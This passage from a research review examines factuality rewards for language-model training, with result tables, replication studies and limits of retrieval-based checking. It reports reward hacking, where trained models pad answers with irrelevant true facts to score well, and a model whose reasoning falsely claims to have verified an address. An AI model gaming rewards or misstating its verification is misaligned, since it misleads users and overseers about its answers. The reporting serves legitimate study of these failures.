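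The KL penalty also limits abstention. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. Without the penalty, a model could maximize its reward by always abstaining. With it, answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions at the optimum of the RLHF objective, so the ratio of correct answers to abstentions stays the same while wrong answers almost disappear.

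In the earlier Marie Curie example, the model gave the correct year with probability 0.20, a wrong year with 0.70 and "I don't know" with 0.10. At the optimum, it would give the correct year 67% of the time and abstain 33% of the time. If the probability of the correct year had started at 0.01, the model would abstain 91% of the time. It would abstain most on questions it rarely answered correctly, provided it sometimes abstained before training. Actual training stops well short of this optimum.

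The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, in percentages. For long answers, hallucination is the share of claims that lacked support. For short ones, it is the share of questions answered wrongly when the prompt allowed "I don't know". The last column averages ten tests of general ability, including mathematics, coding and following instructions.

| Training | Hallucination, long | Hallucination, short | AlpacaEval | General ability |
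|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, judge's overall rating | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO, no contradictions | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

With the no-contradiction reward, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6. Nearly all of the reduction was in unsupported claims, and the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6).

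On PopQA's questions about little-known facts, the trained model abstained 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Correct answers fell from about 20% of all questions to 18%. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% afterwards, so the model had not lost the knowledge. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, correct answers fell more, from about 49% to 44%.

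The paper argues that all-or-nothing rewards are harder to exploit than continuous ones such as VeriScore, and cites the drop in the VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score from 54.7 to 42.2. But its description of that baseline mentions no relevance term. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o's judgments also went against the model trained without that term and favored the one trained with it. The drop is therefore evidence against rewarding precision alone, not against the full reward used by Chen and colleagues.

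A better reason to judge the whole answer comes from a variant that rewarded the *share* of claims the evidence did not contradict. The model trained this way added true but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell.

Other researchers have sought a compromise between these rewards. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) found that all-or-nothing rewards made long answers "safer but thinner" in two small models. The best balance came from a reward that combined evidence, relevance and a rubric (a list of points a good answer should cover), without an all-or-nothing condition. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps that condition and requires support for every claim, but subtracts a penalty based on information density. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses padding more directly by adding a reward for answers in which each part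 is correct and necessary.

### Replications in 2026

Neither reward has done nearly as well in other researchers' experiments. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train five models of up to 14 billion parameters with each reward. They measured precision with VeriScore, using GPT-5 as the checker, and averaged it over five sets of prompts.

| Model | Before | VeriScore, detail and relevance | No contradictions |
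|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4% | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 55.5% | 54.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B gained only 0.1 points from a version of the reward that had given it 23.1 points in the original experiment. Its answers became more complete, with VeriScore recall rising from 67.7% to 80.6%, but about the same share of their claims lacked support as before. The largest model did slightly better than most, but the difference is too small to show that the rewards work better on larger models.

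These runs used different training questions, and they were baselines for the researchers' own method, so the researchers had less reason to tune them. Their method uses supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable and to base its answer on the reliable steps. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's precision to 70.4%, although the training labels and test scores both came from VeriScore.

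Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five methods, including GRPO with the three-term reward. With GRPO, precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, compared with a published rise from 25.9% to 47.1%, and supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per answer. But they trained for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the original run, and updated a small set of added parameters, so it is unclear whether a full run would reproduce the published gain.

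They also repeated the FLAME experiment with DPO on Llama-2 70B. FLAME improved factuality on biographies by 2.6 points over ordinary DPO, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. Its answers beat the ordinary DPO model's only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original, which casts doubt on the claim that FLAME's factuality training did not reduce helpfulness. They had to use their own reward models and a newer judge, and either could have contributed to the difference.

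The most worrying result for honesty comes from short questions, and tests on long answers alone would not have shown it. On SimpleQA, the starting Llama model abstained 81% of the time and answered 15% of the questions wrongly. After fine-tuning and GRPO with the three-term reward, it abstained 41% of the time and answered 53% wrongly. Fine-tuning caused almost all of this change, since the fine-tuned model's results were nearly the same before and after GRPO. Each fine-tuning example was the most precise of ten attempts at a question, which may have taught the model always to attempt an answer.

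### The limits of checking by retrieval

The two rewards make opposite mistakes when evidence is missing. VeriScore counts a true claim as unsupported if the search finds nothing to confirm it, so training favours well-documented facts. The no-contradiction reward accepts an invented detail that no page mentions, which could encourage fabrications that are hard to check. The biography results in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* are reassuring on this point, because the final test required evidence for each claim and there were still far fewer unsupported ones.

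The source used to check facts can affect measured precision more than the training does. When Amatya and colleagues checked the starting model's biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web searches, precision fell from 35% to 14%. The GRPO model scored slightly below the starting model when checked against web searches, but significantly above it when checked against Wikipedia.

Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims by hand. On the claims where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Used as a reward, it would seldom credit an unsupported claim but would often penalise a supported one.

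VeriScore doesn't check relevance. When asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, one of the reproduced models said it had no information about him, then listed general facts about garden designers. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. Amatya and colleagues call such padding reward hacking, and found it in 36% of the GRPO model's biographies. But the rate was between 36% and 46% for all the models that wrote at length, so GRPO does not seem to have made padding on biographies more common.

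Checking each claim also takes a lot of time and computing power. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, but the checker used 32 high-end GPUs in addition to the 40 that ran GRPO. Their DPO run used 16. The no-contradiction check is two to four times faster than a VeriScore reward because it reads the whole answer at once.

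Both teams scored answers with different models in training and testing, so their results are less circular than F-DPO's. But Chen and colleagues used VeriScore's procedure in both stages, so padding that scores well in training will also score well in testing. They did not have people check the answers, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer.

Their reward also doesn't measure whether the model's reasoning is truthful, because VeriScore checks only the final answer. In an example about New York's Bellevue Hospital, the trained model left out the annual visit count that the starting model had invented. But in its reasoning about the hospital's address, it wrote, "This information should be correct, as I've verified it before," although it had no search tool and had verified nothing.
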